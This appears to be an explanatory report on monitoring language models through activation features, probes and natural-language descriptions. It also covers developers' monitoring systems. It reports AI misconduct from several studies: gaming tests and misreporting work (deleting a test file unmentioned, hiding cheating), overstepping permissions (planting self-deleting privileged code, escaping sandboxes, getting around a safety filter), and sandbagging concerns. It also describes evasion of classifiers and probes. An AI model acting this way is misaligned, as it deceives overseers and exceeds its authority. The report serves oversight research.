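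A developer with weeks to go until release can use slow methods and sort through many false alarms, but a monitor that runs while the model works may have only a moment. Suppose an agent writes a 20-token command that deletes a folder. An alarm on the tenth token can prevent the deletion if the software waits for the monitor before running the command, but an alarm during the agent's next message comes too late.

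An early warning is stronger evidence if researchers predicted it. Researchers who already know that a model misbehaved can search its features for ones that rose beforehand, and they will usually find some. If each of a million features has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rising by luck, about 100 will do so. To make a prediction, researchers have to choose the feature and the threshold first, then count how often misbehavior follows when the feature crosses that threshold and how often it doesn't.

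### Comparing GPT-4o before and after bad training

The best-known claim of an early warning comes from an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had discovered that when GPT-4o trains on examples of insecure code, it starts to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by training it on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

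They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the original model and each retrained one on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$, they averaged its value over the tokens of these conversations and computed the change:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

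The researchers ranked the features by their average change across nine models trained on bad data and took the top 1,000. They then added each feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations to see whether this alone made the model malicious. For the most promising features, they used the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They settled on ten features, each of which made the original model misaligned when turned up and made the misaligned models behave better when turned down.

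Researchers and OpenAI's o3 model labeled the ten features last, by reading the texts on which each one fired most strongly. For the feature with the largest effect, the web texts were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the chats included many jailbreaks, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. They then checked the name against jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. The feature's highest value distinguished prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules from harmless prompts (AUROC 0.96) and from other kinds of jailbreak (AUROC 0.93).

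Searching the labels would have had mixed results here. A developer might look for "toxic persona", but several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm and satire, including one for harsh reviews of films or products. Few people would have chosen to monitor those features before seeing their effects.

### How early the feature rose

Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad data to find out how much it takes to cause the fault.

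| Bad data | Share at which the feature had clearly risen | Share at which the behavioural test registered misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5% (300 examples) | 75% (4,500 examples) |
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% (300 examples) | 25% (1,500 examples) |

At 5%, the models still scored 0% on the behavioural test. The team concludes that monitoring features can reveal undesirable behaviour earlier than a standard test does.

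However, "earlier" here means at a lower proportion of bad data, not sooner in training. Each model in the comparison had finished its training, so the experiment doesn't show how much notice a developer would get during a single run that was going wrong. The models trained on 5% bad data passed the test, and no later result showed whether the alarm was right. The same doubt applies to a misaligned model that the team repaired by training it on good health advice. Its malicious answers fell to 0.5%, but the feature stayed above its original level, which could mean either that some of the fault remained or that the feature no longer tracked it well. An alarm at 5% would still be useful as a check on the training data, since a developer would want to know about 300 bad examples regardless of their effect on the model.

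The behavioural test may also have been too coarse. If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers in a row, its true rate of malicious answers could still be as high as about 0.3%. When the team tested a wider range of behaviours, they found that it took a smaller share of bad code to make the models write insecure code more often than to increase the broader faults. A developer who tested the trained task directly would therefore have had an earlier warning without looking at any features. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly reports that when a test reduces misalignment to a single rate, a low rate can hide substantial shifts in individual behaviours. The coarseness of the test probably explains some of the feature's lead over it.

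Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned, so they recognised the signal after the fact. Another of their experiments comes closer to a prediction, because they had already chosen the feature and the new model had a different fault. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. Further tests showed that the cheating model had become more deceptive. For example, it was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have. The team calls this suggestive evidence of an early warning. However, it comes from only one model, and turning the feature up in GPT-4o didn't increase deception about missing tools, although it made the model more likely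 to remove safety checks and invent facts.

The toxic persona feature's activation also barely rose in a case where a developer might have wanted a warning. After a few steps of training on ordinary human-written data, GPT-4o began to give some malicious answers along with many incoherent ones. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, and if so, the low activation was correct. But a developer who monitored only this feature would have missed the malicious answers.

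All of this requires prompts that bring out a known fault. To see what a developer could do without such prompts, the team ranked the features again by how much they changed on the training examples. The toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A person can read 100 labels in an afternoon, so this is the paper's most promising result for finding faults that nobody has thought of. Still, the team already knew which four features to look for. A fair test would give people this list along with lists from healthy models, without telling them what was wrong, and count how often they picked out the faulty model's list. Wang and colleagues also say that their case was fairly easy, because the fault was known, a grader could spot it, and the training was short.

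### Repeating the comparison in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after training them on bad medical advice. They measured how training had changed the average activation just before the model's reply, and looked for the features whose directions best matched that change. Claude labeled these features and rated how relevant each was to misalignment. The researchers used the labels, ratings and steering tests to pick ten features for each model, including ones for "uncensored" AI characters, psychological manipulation and fictional villains. Setting the ten features to zero significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

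In Llama, the ten features rose most after training on bad data, but they also rose surprisingly far after training on good data. A monitor that compared a retrained model only with the original could therefore raise a false alarm after harmless training. To avoid this, the developer would need to know how much the features usually rise when nothing is wrong.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this by comparing a model retrained on harmful medical, legal or security examples with one retrained on good examples from the same field. Changes due to the subject should then cancel out. They studied four open models of between 7 and 27 billion parameters and looked at the 200 features that rose most in each field. Most of these had labels unrelated to misalignment, such as those about the structure of a conversation.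 Using the labels and their own judgement, the researchers picked 126 candidates across the four models, and 25 of them (20%) made a well-behaved model misaligned when turned up.

For three of the models, the team also tested 50 features drawn at random from the same pools, and these did far worse. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers at each feature's best setting, averaged over the features in each group.

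| Model | Chosen with the help of labels | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that labels help people find features that matter. The size of the rise didn't predict which features would have an effect, so a developer couldn't have used it instead of the labels. The strongest feature was in Gemma 3 27B and was labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona". It produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad data.

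But the people reading the labels knew they were looking for the cause of emergent misalignment. The experiment also tests whether features can cause the misalignment, not whether their activation rises before it appears. Vetter and colleagues didn't vary the share of bad data, so the evidence for the gap Wang and colleagues saw between 5% and 25% or 75% still comes only from GPT-4o.

To test a monitor's predictions, researchers have to set it up on some models and then try it on others. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this with saved versions of models from different points in training. Its monitor uses directions for seven traits instead of labelled features. It estimates the misalignment rate from how far the model has drifted along these directions, and raises an alarm if the estimate is above 6%. A simple baseline that used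 only the size of the drift along its main axis classified 88.7% of the versions correctly, but missed 18.9% of the dangerous ones. The monitor estimates the misalignment that a behavioural test would find in the same version of the model. It could spare a developer from running the test at every step, but it isn't designed to give an earlier warning than the test would.

### Turning labels into hypotheses about a training run

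In these experiments, the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Another group used labels to look for changes that nobody had listed in advance. They studied two runs that trained a model to play *Diplomacy*, a strategy game in which players negotiate and can break their promises. One run had succeeded and the other had failed.

The researchers took 1,800 records of play from the two runs and put them through Gemma 3 27B and one of its public autoencoders, which has about 262,000 features. They kept only the tokens the playing model had written. For each feature, they summed its values over each record and measured whether the total tended to rise or fall during training. Single features were often noisy or uninteresting, so the researchers had a language model read the labels and group related features under one description. They treated each description as a hypothesis about how the model's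 behaviour had changed.

One group of features suggested that the model increasingly played the role of Napoleon, which makes some sense because it was playing France. Another suggested that it sent more and more duplicate messages, and a simple text search confirmed this. Training gave the model 0.2 points for every message, so the duplicates were a mild form of reward hacking. The model also wrote more duplicate diary entries, for which it got no points.

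To test the hypotheses, the researchers showed language models pairs of excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. The hint significantly improved the models' answers for 90% of the hypotheses from grouped features and 45% of those from single features. The researchers also had a language model summarise the records and propose hypotheses from the summaries, but only 21% of those helped. Even so, people who train models to play *Diplomacy* rated the hypotheses from summaries highest. The summaries also revealed strategic behaviour and bugs in the game software that the features had missed.

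The hypotheses were less useful to people. In a study with 25 participants, most hypotheses from summaries and some from features made people worse at the same task. The researchers think this may be because participants saw shorter excerpts and only three examples per hypothesis. When the researchers added their ten best features to the untrained model's instructions, the model's average score rose by about 14%.

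The method found the duplicate messages although nobody had set it up to look for them, so labels can point to a problem that developers haven't thought of. This finding wasn't an early warning, though, because the researchers analysed the runs after they had ended and used early and late records together to find the trends. A developer could check the resulting hypotheses after every few batches of a new run. The text search would be enough to check for duplicate messages.

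### Searching Claude Mythos Preview's training for misconduct

Anthropic used features while training a commercial model, as described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The team started with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept, and the team used these to find matching features. They therefore relied on contrasting examples as well as labels. They later added features that had stood out when they investigated particular transcripts.

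During training, Anthropic regularly sampled the model's work and recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript. The team flagged a transcript if any feature's value was above that feature's 99th percentile on a reference set. Because false alarms add up across features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag if there were 50 independent features. Anthropic had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and removed the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The team then reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

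In one flagged episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the computer for files showing how its work would be graded. It eventually found them. In another, the model had only web browser tools but found a way to run system commands. Features for "security bypass" and "snooping" fired as it considered the idea and carried it out. A third episode was closer to a false alarm. The model had to delete some files but lacked a tool to do so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired, although the solution was valid. Anthropic was still concerned, because rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

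Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, so those warnings came early enough to affect the finished model. The team had also decided in advance to look for the concepts on the original list. But the team presents the episodes as case studies, which can't show how many of the flagged transcripts contained misconduct or how much misconduct went unflagged.

Some faults would leave nothing for this kind of monitoring to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists bad behaviour that a model learns in its first stage of training and that later training fails to remove, faults that arise from many examples that look harmless individually, and a model that deliberately hides its aims. It also reports that checks before the run missed some flawed training tasks, so the model trained on them.

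A warning can also come before release but after the model has done something wrong in real work. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview for their own programming. In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a settings file that would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have and then delete itself. Features for backdoors and malware were active as the model made the plan, and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it wrote the code. Anthropic examined this session because of what the model had done, so the features helped to explain the incident but didn't reveal it.

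These cases suggest that some features respond to conduct as well as subject matter. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and tell the user in a comment to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking rules fired as it wrote the comment, although the text didn't mention any of these.

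The dictionary also had at least one gap, which showed up when the model was told to fix some failing tests without changing any test files. The model deleted a test file that its fix had broken, and didn't mention this in its report. A feature for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion. On about 10% of tokens, a second method, which writes a description of each activation, found signs that the model was considering how someone would grade its work. The team found no feature for this, and suspects that the dictionary may have been too small to learn one.

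### A new description for each activation

Anthropic's researchers published that second method in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models that both start as copies of the monitored one. The first takes a single activation $x$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it, $z$. The second gets only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If $R(z)$ is its attempt, training makes

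$$\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible on average. This is the same kind of reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder uses, but the activation has to pass through text instead of a list of feature values. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A natural language autoencoder writes a new description every time, so it doesn't depend on old labels being right and can mention a concept that has no feature. But it doesn't produce a number that a developer can compare with a threshold, so another language model has to read the descriptions and decide whether they mention the problem.

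The training also doesn't check whether a description is true, so a description can help rebuild the activation and still contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and didn't become rarer with more training. For example, the system's description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

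In their main test, the researchers looked for signs that a model had detected it was being evaluated without saying so. This matters for every warning that depends on behavioural tests, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects one. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 tokens had a description that mentioned a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, its own text never mentioned being tested.

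The cut-off was set at 5% because the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate on ordinary use could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so results just above 5% mean little. Small grading errors also add up, because the method flags a response if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions testing. If the grader wrongly saw a mention of testing in one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses.

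Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested predictions about how the measure should change. It should be higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It should rise when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of a test and fall when they pushed the other way. It should also fall when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. The results mostly matched these predictions, although some of the differences after rewriting were too small to be sure of. The researchers treat the measure as a way to compare evaluations, not as an estimate of how often the model thinks it's in a test.

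The method failed in one case where its results could be checked against what the model wrote. In an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed Opus 4.6 suspecting a test less often than its written responses did. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test.

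In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an earlier version of the method and found that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of its turns in simulated audits, usually without saying so. In Claude Code sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. When the team suppressed directions related to this awareness in an early version of the model, that version became somewhat more willing to help with misuse. Developers can learn from this result that their behavioural tests make the model look a little better than it is.

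Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their method with a sparse autoencoder in a mock pre-release investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to work out why the model behaved oddly. With their method's natural language descriptions, the agent could find the underlying cause even without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a biased scorer. Neither tool had been trained on documents about those biases, though the describing model started as a copy of the target and so contained some of that knowledge.

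The second method takes too much compute to run on everything. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider full coverage impractical for longer transcripts or during a large training run. Feature values take far less compute, so a developer could use features to pick out suspicious passages and describe only those with the second method. Passages where no feature fires would then also go without a description.

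### Before an answer ends or an action takes effect

NExT-Guard's alarms tended to come close to the first unsafe token, which is early enough to stop the rest of a harmful answer.

Agents often plan before they act, which leaves more time for a warning. In the Mythos Preview episodes, features for bypassing security and for backdoors fired while the model was still planning. A monitor watching those features with a suitable threshold might have stopped the model before it acted. But the researchers found these signals in finished transcripts, so the episodes don't show how often a live alarm would have interrupted legitimate work.

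Sometimes a monitor has nothing to detect at first. In one session, the model had instructions not to look at certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer to its task appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which is consistent with an honest mistake. Features for cheating became active once the model had seen the answer. Features for avoiding suspicion followed as it widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look too accurate. A monitor could have caught the cover-up before the model submitted its work, but it could not have caught the search.

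In one comparison that included harmless cases, Anthropic looked at the turns just before an early version of Mythos Preview did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and compared them with similar sessions in which it stopped to think. On average, directions for positive emotions, such as feeling relaxed, were more active before the destructive actions, while directions for negative emotions and careful thinking were less active. The team hadn't expected the result for emotions, and few developers trying to prevent file deletion would have searched for a "relaxed" label. A difference between averages also doesn't show whether an alarm could identify individual cases.

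A feature that seems more obviously relevant could give misleading alarms. In a session where the model searched a computer's memory for passwords, the team increased the activation of a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model became less likely to continue and more likely to refuse, apparently because the feature also represents the action as bad. If the feature's activation also rises for this reason without intervention, an alarm based on it could go off just as the model is about to stop.

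Natural language descriptions gave a warning well in advance in one case and no advance warning in another. In the first case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned any other. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. They had chosen the five conversations because the model switched languages, so they can't say how often the descriptions mention another language when the model doesn't switch.

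In the other example, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the calculator had returned a different number. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the mismatch as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A monitor can't catch a fault like this before the misleading answer appears, because there is no earlier plan to detect.

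## What developers run on their models today

By late 2026, the largest developers monitored their models mainly with other language models that read the output and with probes trained on marked examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all described such systems, but none of them is known to use labelled features to raise alarms on live traffic. Anthropic came closest when it used features to pick out suspicious transcripts during the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

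To monitor an agent, developers typically have another frontier model review its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Developers often build these reviewers from their own internal models. The reviewers are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

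### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring internal traffic. Activation probes form the bottom layer, followed by a language model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond at the end, with the aim of stepping in before an incident escalates.

Each layer probably uses more resources than the one below it and handles less traffic. A probe scores activations the model has already computed, a reviewer has to read the transcript, and an investigating agent may have to read other material as well. None of these layers needs feature labels, although an investigating agent could use them.

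In March 2026, AINews reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor, built on GPT-5.4, was reviewing tens of millions of sessions by the company's internal coding agents and flagging misbehaviour within 30 minutes. The most common problems were deception, hiding uncertainty and getting around restrictions, each in less than 1% of traffic. The monitor had not found scheming, sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) in real use. It had caught every incident employees reported, and others they had missed.

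Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 sessions in every 10 million, which may be one reason the October system has agents investigate before people do. The match with employees' reports is limited evidence, because employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a well-hidden act. A delay of up to 30 minutes may limit the damage, but it is too long to stop an agent from deleting a folder.

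The March monitor had access to whole conversations, including the agent's written reasoning and tool outputs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups.

In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor wasn't running at the time. Independent evaluators should test six claims about monitoring, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn, and the first is that monitors cover every internal use.

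OpenAI now tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors. Earlier in the summer, limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that before restoring some access, OpenAI tested the updated safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved.

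A replay can show only whether a monitor catches a fault the developer already knows about. OpenAI made its claim about the Hugging Face breach after learning what the monitor needed to detect, so the claim has the same limit.

### Anthropic's probe for weapons requests

For models in public use, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* aims to protect against both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published more detail about probes for misuse.

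Anthropic's researchers introduced Constitutional Classifiers++ in early 2026 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their previous system used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. Attackers could get past it by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that nobody could interpret it without the prompt. The new system replaces the two classifiers with one that judges each response in the context of the whole conversation. This cut the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts.

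Running a language model on every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the researchers put a linear probe in front of it. The probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. If $s_t$ is its score for token $t$, the monitor uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}$$

A single odd token therefore has little effect. The researchers also changed how they trained the probe. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and a probe that had to call every token in it harmful would learn to raise alarms on ordinary openings. They therefore weighted each token's error, in essence by

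$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar{s}_u}}$$

This puts most of the weight on the tokens that the probe scores highest. The probe is therefore penalized little for giving the opening of a harmful conversation a low score, while its penalty on a harmless conversation depends mostly on the highest score it gives any token. Removing either the averaging or the weighting roughly tripled the success rate of attacks.

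In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score. The combination does better than either alone because their errors only partly overlap. The system refuses 0.05% of traffic, down from 0.38%, and uses a fortieth of the computation that the full-conversation classifier needs. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage would cut computation to about an eighteenth, so the second stage must also use less computation per conversation than the full-conversation classifier.

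Testers found serious weaknesses in this system at a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, or one in 200,000. This was the lowest rate in the comparison, but weaknesses were so rare that the ranking may depend on a handful of discoveries. More than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets around the safeguards on a wide range of requests).

Screening also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. Suppose a probe first selects 5,500 of the conversations, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the monitor's, the monitor flags about 86 harmful conversations and 54 harmless ones. About 61% of its flags are correct, compared with 8% without the probe.

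However, the second stage never examines the conversations that the probe lets through, so a developer could use labelled features for this screening only if the features missed very few harmful conversations. If a feature has a sensitivity of 50%, the second stage can catch at most half of the harmful conversations. Tian and colleagues found that about 6% of well-labelled features had a sensitivity of 50% or less, even on texts resembling the features' own examples.

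### Google DeepMind's trouble with long prompts

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini, its main family of language models. The team trained them on short prompts because training on long ones would have cost 22 times as much. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these requests in long prompts. An ordinary attention probe, which learns how much each token should count, missed 88%.

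The attention probe fails on long prompts because its weights must add up to 1. Suppose a suspicious token has a raw weight of 3,000 and each harmless token has a raw weight of 1. The suspicious token gets 75% of the total weight in a prompt with 1,000 harmless tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt with a million.

The best design limits the average to 10 neighbouring tokens at a time and then takes the highest result. In a simplified form, with $q$ and $v$ as the two lists of weights that an attention probe learns, the score is

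$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{u=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot x_u}\,(v \cdot x_u)}{\sum_{u=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt no longer dilutes the score. This probe missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, even though the team trained it on short ones. Because adding text can raise the highest score but never lower it, a developer also needs to measure false alarms on long harmless prompts.

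The team's probes detected attacks at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, did when prompted to look for them, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using Flash for 8% of prompts and the probe for the rest produced fewer errors than using Flash for all of them.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, to search for better probes. It closed about half the gap between the ordinary attention probe and the best design people had produced, though it sometimes exploited flaws in how the team scored its designs.

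Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and check only prompts, so they don't catch a harmful response to a prompt that looks innocent. Existing jailbreaks got past every method more than 1% of the time. An attacker who can study the probe is more dangerous. Henry cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's recall to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

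Both companies designed these systems to stop people from misusing a model. Their results don't show whether the probes would detect a model that deceives its user or hides its own mistakes.

### Why developers chose probes

The table shows how each monitor finds its cases and whether it involves features or their labels. The table includes Rakuten's filter for personal data and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training.

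| System | How it finds cases | Part played by features and labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal agents | Probes, then language models and agents | None known |
| Anthropic, weapons requests | Probe, then probe and classifier together | None known |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattack requests | Probe, then a language model | None known |
| Rakuten, personal data | Classifier trained on features | Features, but chosen with marked data |
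| Anthropic, Mythos Preview's training | Features with unusually high values | Features, found with contrasting texts and labels |

Developers put a probe in front of a reviewing language model because the probe needs far less computation, but this doesn't explain why they prefer a probe to a labelled feature. If an activation contains 4,000 numbers, a linear probe and a single feature each need about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a reviewing model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Fifty chosen features would therefore add almost no computation. A full dictionary of a million features would need about 4 billion multiplications, half as many as the reviewing model, but an alarm on chosen features doesn't require the full dictionary.

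Probes have an advantage over labelled features here because developers know what they want to detect. A company that wants to block help with biological weapons can write a rule about what to allow, collect examples of what the rule allows and forbids, and train a probe to separate them. Large developers can pay for labelled examples and get more from their testers' attacks. A feature labelled "biological weapons" may also respond to arms-control treaties and history lessons.

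Labelled features save the most work when a developer has many harms to cover, the list of harms changes often and labelled examples are scarce. Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their probes in nearly the opposite situation. A developer might still train a dictionary of features if several teams can share it, or if it needs to find out what a classifier has learned.

Goodfire argues that using a second language model to judge everything is too slow and expensive, and points to an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, those transcripts would total almost a trillion tokens, which would cost about $1 million to read once at $1 per million tokens. A large company can afford that after a serious incident, but probably not for every conversation with its models.

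More detailed investigation costs far more per transcript. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent about $400,000 on language models to study the Hugging Face incident, as Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. METR had to ask OpenAI to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

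Goodfire also proposes using its reward-hacking probes during training. A developer could pause a run when the model starts to cheat, or use the probes' alarms to find tasks that are impossible to solve honestly and fix them before training continues.

### When a model's text reveals less

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could become less effective as AI develops. This appears to have begun. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

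One reason is that models can do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A model may also tamper with its own transcripts. The agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete theirs because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful small-scale fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

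Behavioural tests can mislead too, if a model recognises them. Henry describes an example from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into a harmful action, it never took that action, but in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test. The researchers then suppressed directions in its activations that they thought represented this suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often, and when some of these directions were suppressed, it took the harmful action in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing random directions had neither effect.

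The rate stayed between zero and 5% in most of these experiments, and even the highest was below the previous model's rate of about 11%. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles rather than prompting it to scheme. Still, as with Mythos Preview, the test had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and the researchers needed access to the model's internals to find that out. This method didn't require labelled features either, since some of the directions came only from the difference between "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

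Less informative text could also weaken one of the probe's main advantages. People usually mark examples of misconduct by reading what a model wrote and did. If the text shows no sign of misconduct, they can't mark it, and a developer has to rely on model organisms or artificial examples that may not resemble real misconduct. Feature labels don't have this problem, although a feature for unspoken misconduct would be just as hard to test.

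Tools for reading activations also have limits. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has shifted from reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems directly. Henry quotes their view that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. These are the models for which developers most need an alternative to reading text.

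Outsiders usually can't read a closed model's activations. Henry suggests they run a smaller open model on the same text and monitor its activations instead, as Rakuten does to detect personal data. This can work for detecting harmful subject matter, but is much less promising for detecting a lie that depends on what the closed model knows.

### Problems nobody listed in advance

Labels are more useful where a developer doesn't yet know what to look for, as with the duplicate messages in the *Diplomacy* training runs.

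Language models can also search for unexpected problems using text alone. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning models to find conversations in which a user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

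In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and invented progress reports, although it couldn't do such work. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted whole rows without making a backup. A third conversation repeated the same unnecessary offer of further help for eight turns in a row. No single message in that conversation was a problem, so an alarm that scored tokens or messages separately could easily have missed the pattern.

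The reasoning models then grouped the faults they had found. Nobody had told them which faults to expect, but the groups matched known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. On a test set that included marked problems, GPT-5 detected faults better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. Searching by feature label therefore competes with a method that needs no dictionary and has improved as models have become more capable.

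But a user whom a model has deceived may have no reason to get upset, and an agent working alone has no user to react. Sheahan reports that the reasoning models found some faults that users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations where something had already upset the user. Features would have the clearest advantage when neither the text nor anyone's reaction shows a problem, as when Mythos Preview's features for evasion and secrecy fired while it wrote an innocent-looking comment.

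### Explaining alarms and investigating incidents

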